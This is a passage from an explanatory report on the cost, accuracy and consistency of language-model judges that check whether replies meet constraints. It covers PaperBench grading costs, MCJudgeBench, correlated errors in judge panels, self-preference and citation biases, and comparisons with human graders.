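$$\text{cost} = n \cdot \frac{u}{60} \cdot w\,(1+f) + T.$$

Suppose the shop pays graders $20 an hour through a platform that adds 20%, and each verdict takes a minute. A human verdict then costs $0.40. A reasoning judge with separate calls and no discounts costs $0.0502 per reply, or about one cent per verdict, so a human verdict costs about 40 times as much. The 90,000 verdicts on soft constraints would cost $36,000 with one grader each and $108,000 with three, against about $900 for the judge. Training ten graders for two hours each would add $480.

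These figures are for simple replies that anyone can grade. If the task needs a doctor or a programmer, the wage may be five times as high and a verdict may take much longer than a minute. But a person who has just read a reply can answer several questions about it without rereading it, so the later verdicts may take less than a minute each.

Nearly all of a program's cost comes before the first verdict. If a programmer who earns $60 an hour spends half an hour writing and testing the shop's two checks, the checks cost $30, or a twentieth of a cent per verdict over 60,000 verdicts. Running the code costs practically nothing.

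This advantage depends on reuse. The constraint "mention each of our three shops exactly once" might occur in a single prompt, to which the ten models write 30 replies in total. Fifteen minutes of programming would cost $15, or $0.50 per verdict, which is more than a person would charge and 50 times the price of the judge. The check would become cheaper than the judge only after about 1,500 verdicts, although having a model write the check can greatly lower this number.

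### PaperBench

The published accounts of PaperBench disclose an unusual amount about cost. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code and running the experiments. They and the papers' original authors broke the work into 8,316 yes-or-no criteria, about 416 per paper. An LLM judge considered each criterion in a separate call, with a prompt containing the paper, the criterion, related criteria and the most relevant files from the agent's work.

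Grading one PaperBench replication took about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, or roughly 120,000 and 4,800 per criterion. Even if an output token costs five times as much as an input token, as on the current price lists, input tokens account for more than 80% of the cost. Shorter reasoning would therefore have saved little, while caching or grading several criteria together could have saved a lot. For the short texts in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, output tokens made up the larger part of the cost.

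Starace and colleagues tested their judges by grading partial replications of five papers by hand and comparing the judges' verdicts with their own. The prices are from early 2025.

| Judge | Cost per paper | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 63% |
| o3-mini | $66 | 83% |
| o1-mini | $72 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 74% |
| o1 | $830 | 84% |

o3-mini was clearly the best value, at about $0.16 per criterion. OpenAI's o1 cost nearly 13 times as much, about $2.00 per criterion, and was only one percentage point more accurate, a difference that could easily be chance with five papers. GPT-4o cost more than o3-mini and was less accurate. For comparison, random verdicts were right 48% of the time.

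In early trials, human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single replication. For their cost comparison, Starace and colleagues assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200 per paper and $2.89 per criterion. Twelve hours seems low, because it leaves under two minutes for each criterion, and their rubrics allowed for criteria that take an expert up to 15 minutes. At 30 hours, a human grader would cost $3,000 per paper. Even compared with the 12-hour estimate, o3-mini cost about an eighteenth as much as a person, while o1 cost more than two-thirds as much.

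In PaperBench, producing the replications cost more than grading them. An agent built on o1 used about $400 of model calls per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with o3-mini cost $1,320, about 14% of the combined total. Grading with o1 would have cost $16,600, about twice as much as producing the replications. Grading was a minor expense because o3-mini, an inexpensive model, happened to be almost as accurate as the best one.

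The proportions are different in evaluations with short answers, like the shop's, where most of the model bill is for judging. A model can write one of the bicycle replies for less than a tenth of a cent if it doesn't reason first, while checking the five constraints in a single call to a reasoning judge costs 2.7 cents.

Repeating a test multiplies both parts of the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts a full PaperBench run at about $9,500, and eight runs, enough to show how much an agent's results vary, at more than $75,000. The same article reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on one round of tests. Eight rounds would cost about $320,000. Repeating the whole test costs much more than repeating only the verdicts, because the agents must redo their work. An evaluator should find out whether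 the noise comes from the agents or the judge before paying for more runs.

Starace and colleagues also tried grading several criteria together, with the judge giving a whole branch of the rubric one score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no for each criterion. On one replication, this cut the grading cost tenfold and barely changed the overall score. They describe the result as preliminary and saw other cases where the method worked badly.

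### Failed calls and small judges

A judge sometimes returns something a program can't use, such as broken JSON or no answer at all, and the evaluator has to pay for another attempt. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $q$, the average number of attempts is $1/q$, so the cost of a usable verdict is

$$\text{adjusted cost} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{q}.$$

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (Huang, Chew and colleagues, 2025) measured $q$ for 20 judge configurations, some of which were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. The judges read 100 software test scripts written in structured English and estimated what percentage of the requirements each script covered. Three senior quality engineers had already annotated the scripts. Each configuration judged all 100 scripts five times.

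First attempts succeeded in 85.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the configuration. The least reliable was the small open model GPT-OSS 20B at high reasoning effort. Retries raised its cost by 18%, but that was a small increase in dollars, from $0.53 to $0.63 per 1,000 evaluations. The formula can underestimate the number of attempts, though, because failures may cluster. GPT-5 Nano at high effort succeeded on 91% of first attempts, which implies an average of 1.10 attempts, but it needed 1.19. Its success rate varied widely among the five runs, so one of them probably went badly wrong.

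A failed joint call loses more verdicts than a failed separate call. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, nine of DeepSeek's separate calls failed and lost nine verdicts, while five failed joint calls lost 24. Dropping such cases instead of retrying them may also distort the results, since long or strange responses could be the ones that make a judge fail.

Price differences between the configurations were far larger than the cost of retries. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy as the average distance from the experts' percentage, so lower scores are better.

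| Judge | Average error, in points | Cost per 1,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.07 | $1.01 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 6.16 | $78.96 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 6.64 | $46.62 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.69 | $23.57 |
| GPT-4o | 8.34 | $16.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 16.83 | $0.45 |

GPT-4o Mini, a small model, was the most accurate of the 20 judges and cost about 1/78 as much as GPT-5 at high effort. Their accuracy gap is within run-to-run variation, so the safer conclusion is that the expensive judge brought no benefit here. More reasoning helped GPT-5 but made the GPT-OSS models slightly worse.

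The same GPT-4o Mini was by far the worst judge on PaperBench. Both results are believable, because estimating the coverage of a short script is much easier than finding a mistake in a large body of code. So nobody can pick a judge by its price or general reputation, and a cheap model is worth testing on the task in question. How much error is acceptable also depends on what the verdicts are for. In their earlier paper *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch got the same ranking of systems from Gemini 3 Flash as from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost five to six times as much. They warn that such a judge may still not be good enough for measuring how often models meet each criterion.

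### Costs that come before the first verdict

Prices per verdict leave out the work of preparing an evaluation. With fixed costs $F$ and a running cost $v$ per verdict, the true average cost over $n$ verdicts is

$$v + \frac{F}{n}.$$

The rubric is often the largest fixed cost. Each PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours of labour over several weeks of drafting, internal review and consultation with the paper's author. Starace and colleagues struggled to train others to write rubrics of the same quality, and the models they tried could not reliably write one from start to finish. If a rubric takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, the 20 rubrics cost $80,000, about 60 times the $1,320 for one round of grading. This cost is spread across everyone who uses the benchmark, so the cost per round becomes small after a few hundred rounds, but a company that writes a detailed rubric for one internal test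 bears all of it.

Gold labels are another fixed cost. Suppose the bicycle shop collects 500 of them and has three people grade each case at $0.40 per verdict, which costs $600. Ten hours spent writing and improving the judge's prompt at $60 an hour cost another $600, bringing the total to $1,200. Each of the judge's verdicts saves $0.39 compared with a single human grader, so the judge pays for itself after about 3,100 verdicts. A one-off check of 200 replies, with three soft constraints each, needs only 600 verdicts, so hiring a person is cheaper.

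Some of this work must be repeated whenever the judge changes, and the evaluator doesn't always decide when that happens. Most of the model names in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment carried no version date, so they warn that later requests under the same names may return different verdicts. Providers also withdraw products. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and customers' fine-tuned models will disappear when OpenAI retires the base models. Anyone who has built a specialised judge on that service will have to build and test a replacement.

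The shop could reuse its 500 labelled cases to test a new judge for about $5 in model calls. But those labels are for replies from old models. If newer models make subtler mistakes instead of promising a five-year warranty, the old cases can't show whether the judge detects them. The shop would then need people to label new replies, at another $600 for 500.

### Which parts of the bill are falling?

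Cheap judges have become much cheaper. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. OpenAI lists its successor, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50. Grading one PaperBench replication took 50 million input and 2 million output tokens, which cost $66 with o3-mini in 2025 and would cost about $6 with GPT-6 Luna at its basic rate.

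Evaluators who always want the best available judge save much less. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.1, its top model on the same price list, costs $10 and $50, a third less. Longer reasoning can cancel out that saving. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 cost more than three times as much at high reasoning effort as at low effort, although the price per token was the same.

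Lower token prices don't reduce wages. Better models may shorten the work of writing checks, prompts and perhaps rubrics, but people still have to produce the gold labels, because these test the model against human judgment. If the price of the shop's judge fell tenfold, the judging bill would drop from $800 to $80, but the gold labels would still cost $600. Human labelling would rise from 43% to 88% of the two costs combined.

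## How accurately and consistently do language models judge single constraints?

MCJudgeBench, which Lee and colleagues released in May 2026, tests how well language models judge one constraint at a time. It has 141 instructions with 653 constraints in total. A small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote one response to each instruction, and human annotators labelled whether the response met each constraint ("yes", "partial" or "no"). Three annotators independently labelled a tenth of the instructions, and their agreement was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

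The judge gets the instruction, the response and the whole list of constraints in one call, and returns one of the three labels for each constraint. Its *accuracy* is the share of the 653 constraints on which its label matches the human one. The second measure, *macro-F1*, looks at each label separately. For the label "no", say, precision $P$ is the share of the judge's "no" verdicts that the annotators agree with, and recall $R$ is the share of the annotators' "no" labels that the judge also gives. The two combine into

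$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the three labels' scores. A rare label therefore counts as much as a common one.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdict varied over five runs | Verdict changed with the prompt's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.821 | 0.607 | 5.7% | 6.4% |
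| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 0.836 | 0.569 | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% |
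| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% |
| *Always "yes"* | *0.850* | *0.31* | *0%* | *0%* |

The last row shows a rule that answers "yes" to every constraint. It is right 85.0% of the time, because the annotators labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no". Only three of the eleven judges did better, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got about five more constraints right.

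The purpose of checking is to find faults, though, and the rule never finds one. A shop that used it would send out the five-year warranty every time. The rule's F1 is 0.92 on "yes" and 0 on the other two labels, so its macro-F1, the average of the three, is 0.31. Every judge scores well above that.

The comparison also shows that the judges are sometimes too strict, not just too lenient. GPT-5.2 without reasoning made 147 errors, but only 98 constraints were unmet or partly met. Even if it misjudged all 98, it must have marked down at least 49 constraints that the response met.

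The benchmark is too small to rank judges that score close together. Sampling error alone is roughly three percentage points either way on accuracy, and up to 17 points on the share of the 33 partial cases that a judge recognises. The benchmark is also only in English, and one small model wrote all the responses. Lee and colleagues chose that model because a stronger one would have failed too rarely to be informative. The judges were therefore tested only on a small model's mistakes, and a leading model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

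### Why failures are the hard part

Judges did best on "yes", worse on "no" and worst by far on "partial". Part of this gap arises because failures are rare. A judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of the constraints that were met would reject about 78 constraints rightly and 56 wrongly on MCJudgeBench, so only 58% of its rejections would be correct. If half of all constraints were failures, that figure would be 89%. A better model under test fails fewer constraints, so a larger share of the judge's rejections are wrong.

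Failures can also be harder to recognise. One friendly phrase may be enough to suggest that a reply is friendly, but a judge has to check every statement to confirm that the reply is faithful to the leaflet, because a single error breaks that constraint.

How hard a violation is to detect depends on how it arose. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) asked models to write one answer that met a constraint and another that deliberately broke it. Four judges caught 98% to 99% of the violations but accepted only 85% to 91% of the compliant answers. Models told to break a constraint probably do so flagrantly, which makes the violations easier to catch. Some of the "compliant" answers may have been faulty, because people inspected only a subset. An earlier filter had also removed constraints on which judges tended to disagree.

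*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on natural responses, where any failures occurred while a model was trying to comply. It contains 3,486 of the more difficult verdicts on such responses. Four judges first assessed each response against its full list of criteria, and the study discarded every case on which all four agreed. The judges then assessed the disputed criteria one at a time. Those on which they now agreed became the easy set, and two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, settled the labels for the hard set. Scores are given as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of met criteria that a judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects, so always answering "yes" scores 50%.

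GPT-4o, a common judge in published benchmarks, fell from 84.4% on the easy set to 56.0% on the hard one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard set, barely better than always answering yes, but Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.0%. Gemini's score may be close to the highest the labels allow, since human annotators agreed with only 85% of them in a sample of 160 drawn from both sets. So newer judges can handle many cases that older ones got wrong, and results for GPT-4o are a poor guide to what a current model can do.

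Judges passed partly met constraints more often than they labelled them "partial", probably because such responses contain some evidence of compliance. Response B describes the mudguards and the rack correctly, so a judge looking for support in the leaflet finds plenty before reaching the warranty. People find these cases difficult too, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the borders of "partial" are open to interpretation. An evaluator can avoid some of this difficulty by wording the constraint so that a single fault violates it, as in "every statement about the bicycle has support in the leaflet".

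A prompt can also shift the balance between the two kinds of error. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses. The most lenient, Fanar, missed about 14 violations for each compliant response it flagged, or 20 with another prompt. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut this number to about five.

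Which types of constraint are hardest depends on the judge. On Pan and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o correctly judged only 67% of requirements on form, such as quantity, format and order, while the reasoning models o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b correctly judged 87%. Models that reason well therefore seem to have much less trouble with counting than the judges in VERIF did. Code is still the better choice for these constraints. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared 12 judges with IFEval's own code, and the judges were right on 81% to 91% of verdicts.

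Reasoning raised macro-F1 in all four of Lee and colleagues' paired comparisons, by 0.018 to 0.051. Pan and colleagues found larger gains, of about seven to nine points of balanced accuracy, when judges wrote out their reasons before the verdict. They also found that GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with a separate call for each criterion and 70.4% with one call for the whole list, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch found no significant difference between the two methods in most of their comparisons. The way Pan and colleagues chose their cases may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. They kept only cases on which joint calls had produced a dispute and relied on separate calls to settle the labels, so their test favours separate calls.

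### The same case, judged again

To measure inconsistency, Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on identical input, with a setting that lets the model vary its output. They counted a constraint as inconsistent if the five verdicts were not all the same. The share of inconsistent constraints ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. This measure is strict because one differing verdict is enough. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was inconsistent on 14.7% of constraints, but two of its runs disagreed on only 7.4% on average.

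Reasoning made three of the four judges less stable, although it raised their macro-F1. Claude Haiku 4.5's instability rate rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. A judge that reasons before giving a verdict can reason differently each time, which would matter most in borderline cases. A stable judge isn't necessarily a good one, since the always-yes rule is perfectly stable.

Lee and colleagues then minimized random variation and changed the form of the prompt by reordering the constraints, laying them out differently, or moving sections around. These changes don't affect the right answer, but 2.9% to 10.5% of verdicts changed. Rewording or rearranging the response changed 3.6% to 7.5% of verdicts, even though annotators had confirmed that every label stayed the same. Constraints about faithfulness were among the least stable for several judges. Some prompt variants also led Llama to produce output that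 a program couldn't read, and counting those failures raises its rate from 10.5% to 27.6%.

Changes of form corrected errors in the verdicts about as often as they introduced them. Many of the unstable verdicts are therefore close to random, and searching for a better order of sections is unlikely to fix them.

Numbered scales, which yes-or-no verdicts don't need, add a more systematic problem. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the numbers on a rubric's levels but kept the descriptions, so that the best level might be 1 instead of 5. The grades should have been the same once converted back to the original scale, but agreement fell in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. In 30 of them, the drop exceeded the judge's ordinary noise by more than 0.02, the study's threshold. The judges seem to associate high numbers with good work even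 when the rubric defines the scale the other way.

### How errors add up over a response

If each verdict is right with probability $a$ and errors are independent, all $m$ verdicts on a response are right with probability $a^m$. With 90% accuracy and the bicycle shop's five constraints, this is $0.9^5$, or 59%. With ten constraints, it is 35%. A judge needs about 98% accuracy on each constraint to get all five verdicts right on nine responses out of ten.

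Suppose the shop sends a reply only if the judge passes every constraint, and the judge wrongly fails 10% of the constraints that a reply meets. Response A meets all five constraints but has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being rejected. Response B has one fault, the warranty. If the judge catches that fault half the time, B has a 33% chance (0.5 × 0.9⁴) of being sent.

Errors are rarely independent, however. A judge that is always right on four-fifths of responses and guesses on the rest, perhaps because they are unusually long, still has an average accuracy of 90%, but it gets all five verdicts right on 81% of responses. Correlation between errors within a response makes the share of fully correct responses higher than the simple formula predicts. This correlation also concentrates the errors in one kind of response, so a model that writes many responses of that kind gets an unreliable score.

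Correlation between judges has the opposite effect, because it weakens the protection that a second opinion gives. A majority of three independent judges, each 90% accurate, would be right 97% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far real panels fall short of this. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

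$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases.

Kohli's main data are sentences that people also often disagree on, so the figures may be worse than they would be for ordinary constraints. But judges also share errors on constraints with a definite answer. All 12 models that Pombal and colleagues tested failed the same five IFEval constraints, and five large judges tended to pass the same responses among these 60 failures. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its panel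 of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, although it still beat each of its members.

Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), votes in juries made up of one kind of Qwen3 judge had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. By Kohli's formula, three such votes are equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones. Running every call three times therefore reduces random changes of verdict but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes consistently.

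### What a judge must see to find a fault

Judges make some mistakes because the prompt leaves out information they need. For example, a response can state the wrong warranty and still read well, with nothing in the text to suggest the error. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges 1,100 claims, first without and then with the document that each claim had to agree with. Balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, was also within these ranges, although it cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore check that the prompt contains the necessary documents before paying for a better model.

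The judge may not need the whole source document. In a test on answers with human-marked errors, a judge given only the three source sentences nearest each claim (11% of the source) found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, but raised somewhat more false alarms. Kumar and colleagues found that the wrong document led to more false alarms than no document, with 20.9 per error-free answer when the judge had another item's source, 12.4 when it had none and 7.5 when it had the correct one.

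Giving the judge a reference answer can help or harm, depending on the task. For questions with a single correct answer, Kumar and colleagues' judge did better with that answer (92%) than with the background text (85%). For news summaries, adding a good human-written summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 77% to 62%, because the judge began rejecting true sentences that the human summary left out. Most open-ended constraints resemble the summary task, so if the shop shows the judge one ideal reply, the judge may reject others that recommend the Alder in a different way.

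In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive judge configurations grade answers to Taiwanese national exam questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well cut the judges' agreement from 0.89 to 0.63 and raised the average grade by 7% of full marks. Without the official answer, the judges had to work out the answer themselves, and extra reasoning began to matter.

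### Length, family and the look of evidence

Language models have a reputation for preferring long answers, polished answers and answers from related models, but most of the evidence comes from tests in which a judge picks the better of two responses. A yes-or-no question about one constraint leaves less room for such preferences. Lin found that judges favored neither longer answers nor answers from their own model family. Claude Sonnet 5's exam answers were more than twice as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's but earned nearly the same average grade, and each model's judges were slightly more lenient toward the other model's answers. However, no person graded the answers, so a preference for length could have hidden a real difference in quality.

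Other results suggest the preference for length shrinks as judges improve but doesn't vanish. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the bias towards responses padded with harmless generic text was 0.547 for a very small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

Pombal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on family preference, because they used constraints that code can check. They measured how often each judge passed constraints that a model had in fact failed, and divided the rate for the judge's own failures by the rate for those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the effect was statistically significant for only two, the larger being 1.30 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it had so few false passes that the true value could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5.

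In a programming test the ratio for GPT-5 was 20, but it compares small numbers because GPT-5 was right on 97% of those verdicts. GPT-5's own failures were probably also subtler than those of weaker models. Among cases of similar difficulty, the ratio was mostly between 7 and 15, still far from neutral. On medical conversations, where many criteria are subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about four points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain. Reasoning didn't lower the ratio. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval, it raised accuracy from 84% to 92% but also raised the ratio from about 1.0 to 1.6. A vote among five model families lowered GPT-5's ratio in the programming test from 20 to 4.

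This bias may also have affected MCJudgeBench. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the three judges that were more accurate than the always-yes rule, comes from the same family as the model that wrote all the responses. Lee and colleagues mention favouritism as a possible reason for the judge's high score.

Language models can favor answers with citations even when the citations add no content. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, paired answers with identical content, one of which also displayed source labels and blocks of evidence. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 86% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47%. Extra length didn't explain the effect, and answers with source labels alone were among those the judges chose most often.

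### Does removing a bias remove real distinctions?

Zhao and colleagues tested five increasingly strict prompts telling judges to ignore citations. The stricter ones stopped judges from rewarding decorative citations. To see what else the prompts changed, the researchers built 100 pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. In each pair, only one answer had citations, and that answer omitted or weakened a step in the argument. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

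Under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer in only 71.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 79.0%, and they called nearly all the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, the three judges chose the complete answer in 2% to 15% of comparisons. That was nearly inevitable because the prompt demanded ties, but the losses under the milder prompt are a real problem. The judges still told right answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time, so a test with only obvious errors would not have revealed these losses.

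Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions by splitting the work into two calls. The first call records each answer's conclusion, how complete its argument is and any unsupported claims, but leaves out the citation formatting. The second compares these records. With this method, the three commercial judges chose the complete answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons, at five to six times the cost of a single call. Some of this success comes from the first call doing part of the judging, since it already notes what is missing.

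Telling the judge to ignore citations would be a mistake if the constraint were "name a source for every claim", because the judge has to check the citations. It also has to read the sources, or it will pass any reply that merely looks well documented.

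## How do language models compare with people as graders?

The judges' error rates on MCJudgeBench, PaperBench and similar tests depend on human gold labels, and some people grade better than others. *Experts* have long experience with the kind of work being graded. The expert essay graders in a study described below had about ten years of scoring experience, and more than half held graduate degrees. *Trained non-experts* have studied the rubric and practised on a few examples with known grades. *Crowd workers* do short paid tasks through a website, often with no training beyond the instructions. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" could refer to any of these groups, and it means little without a figure for how often the humans agree with one another.

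### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people check whether 100 of the bicycle shop's replies are friendly, and each of them passes 90. They both pass 83 replies, both fail 3 and disagree about the other 14, so they agree on 86%. That sounds good, but two people who each passed 90 replies at random would agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

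Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For the friendly replies, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. If each grader had passed only 50 replies and they still disagreed about 14, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. High raw agreement is least informative when nearly every response meets the constraint, as is usual with good models. For grades on a scale, *weighted kappa* treats a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

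Disagreement between people also limits how well any judge can agree with them. If two graders are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and err independently, they agree on 82%. A judge that is always right agrees with either grader on only 90%, because the grader is wrong on the other 10%. So 82% agreement with one person could mean that the judge is as good as a person, and 95% would be suspicious because the judge would have to share some of that person's mistakes.

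A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another without having better judgment than they do. If 80% of people would call a reply friendly, two people picked at random will agree about it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always gives the majority verdict will agree with a random person 80% of the time.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on MT-Bench more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another. The 58 human graders were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts. Graders chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person in 85% of comparisons in the first round of questions, and two people agreed in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

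Random guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. Correcting for chance as kappa does turns GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties into 0.70, and its 66% with ties into 0.49. Leaving out ties removed about a third of the comparisons, including every one in which GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers were swapped, because the paper counted those as ties.

Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot, so many of the comparisons were easy. The 80% figure is a fair summary of how well GPT-4 could tell good chatbots from bad ones in 2023, but it is weak evidence of whether a judge will notice a five-year warranty in an otherwise good reply.

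When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. They may have overlooked something the first time, or GPT-4 may simply have written a persuasive explanation.

### Five ways of grading, tested by RAND

A judge doesn't have to equal an expert to be useful, because many evaluators can't afford experts and would otherwise hire non-experts. RAND, an American research organisation, made this comparison in a report of April 2026. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used four collections of work that already had expert grades:

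- 235 argumentative essays by school students, which two or three experienced scorers had each graded from 1 to 6
- 596 responses to requests for harmful content, from the benchmark HarmBench, with scores from 0 to 3 that combine three people's yes-or-no verdicts
- 48 answers to specialised biology questions, which three biologists with doctorates had marked against lists of 1 to 22 items
- 70 attempts by AI agents to order a DNA sequence from a supplier, which biologists with doctorates had graded from 0 to 6

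The judges were four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini version of each) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of which reasons at length before answering. Dev and colleagues tried five methods and measured the average gap between a judge's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale.

The simplest method gives the judge the experts' rubric and asks for a score in one call. In the second, a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. For the biology answers and the DNA orders, a third method has the judge check each rubric item in a separate call and then adds up the results. For the essays and the harmful requests, a fourth method has a model split the general rubric into criteria, and software then searches for the weights that best reproduce a set of example grades. The fifth uses DSPy, a program that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the one that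 does best on example grades. To reduce the need for expert labels, GPT-4.1 wrote the examples for the last two methods and o4-mini graded them.

The table gives the error of each method, averaged over the five judges.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric, one call | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
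| Separate call for each item | – | – | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Weighted criteria | 15.6% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Automatically tuned prompt | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Giving the judge the experts' own rubric in a single call produced the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of judge and test, and tied for the lowest in another. It also beat Prometheus, a family of small open models trained to grade. On the essays, the five general-purpose judges had errors of 12% to 14%, against 29% for Prometheus. Dev and colleagues attribute Prometheus's higher error mainly to the older, weaker model it is built on.

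Dev and colleagues suspect that automatic tuning fitted the prompts too closely to the artificial examples. Some of the worst results look more like the effect of broken prompts. On the harmful requests, four of the judges had errors of 43.6% or 43.7% with the rewritten rubric, and on the DNA orders, four had errors of exactly 18.8% with the tuned prompt. Different models rarely have error rates that match to three digits, so these prompts probably made them give almost every response the same score. These results are a good reason to check a judge's raw output before using it, but they are weak evidence against rewriting rubrics in general.

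Separate calls helped the smaller judges on the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, and the two mini models improved by two or three percentage points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o got slightly worse. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be chance. On the DNA orders, separate calls were worse for all five judges. Rao and Callison-Burch also compared joint and separate calls and found neither consistently better.

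The poor results for weighted criteria are not evidence against checking constraints one at a time. The essay experts gave each essay a single overall grade, so grading the parts requires guessing how much each part mattered to them. The shop's warranty constraint has its own gold label, so it needs no weight. Of the four tests, the one on biology answers, where each item earned one point, is the closest to this kind of checking.

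### A non-expert for $300, or GPT-4.1 for 19 cents

To compare GPT-4.1 with people, Dev and colleagues recruited three non-experts for each of two tests. Three administrative assistants practised on eight essays and then graded 47 each, with no overlap. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded all 48 biology answers without training. GPT-4.1 graded the same work in one call, using the experts' rubric.

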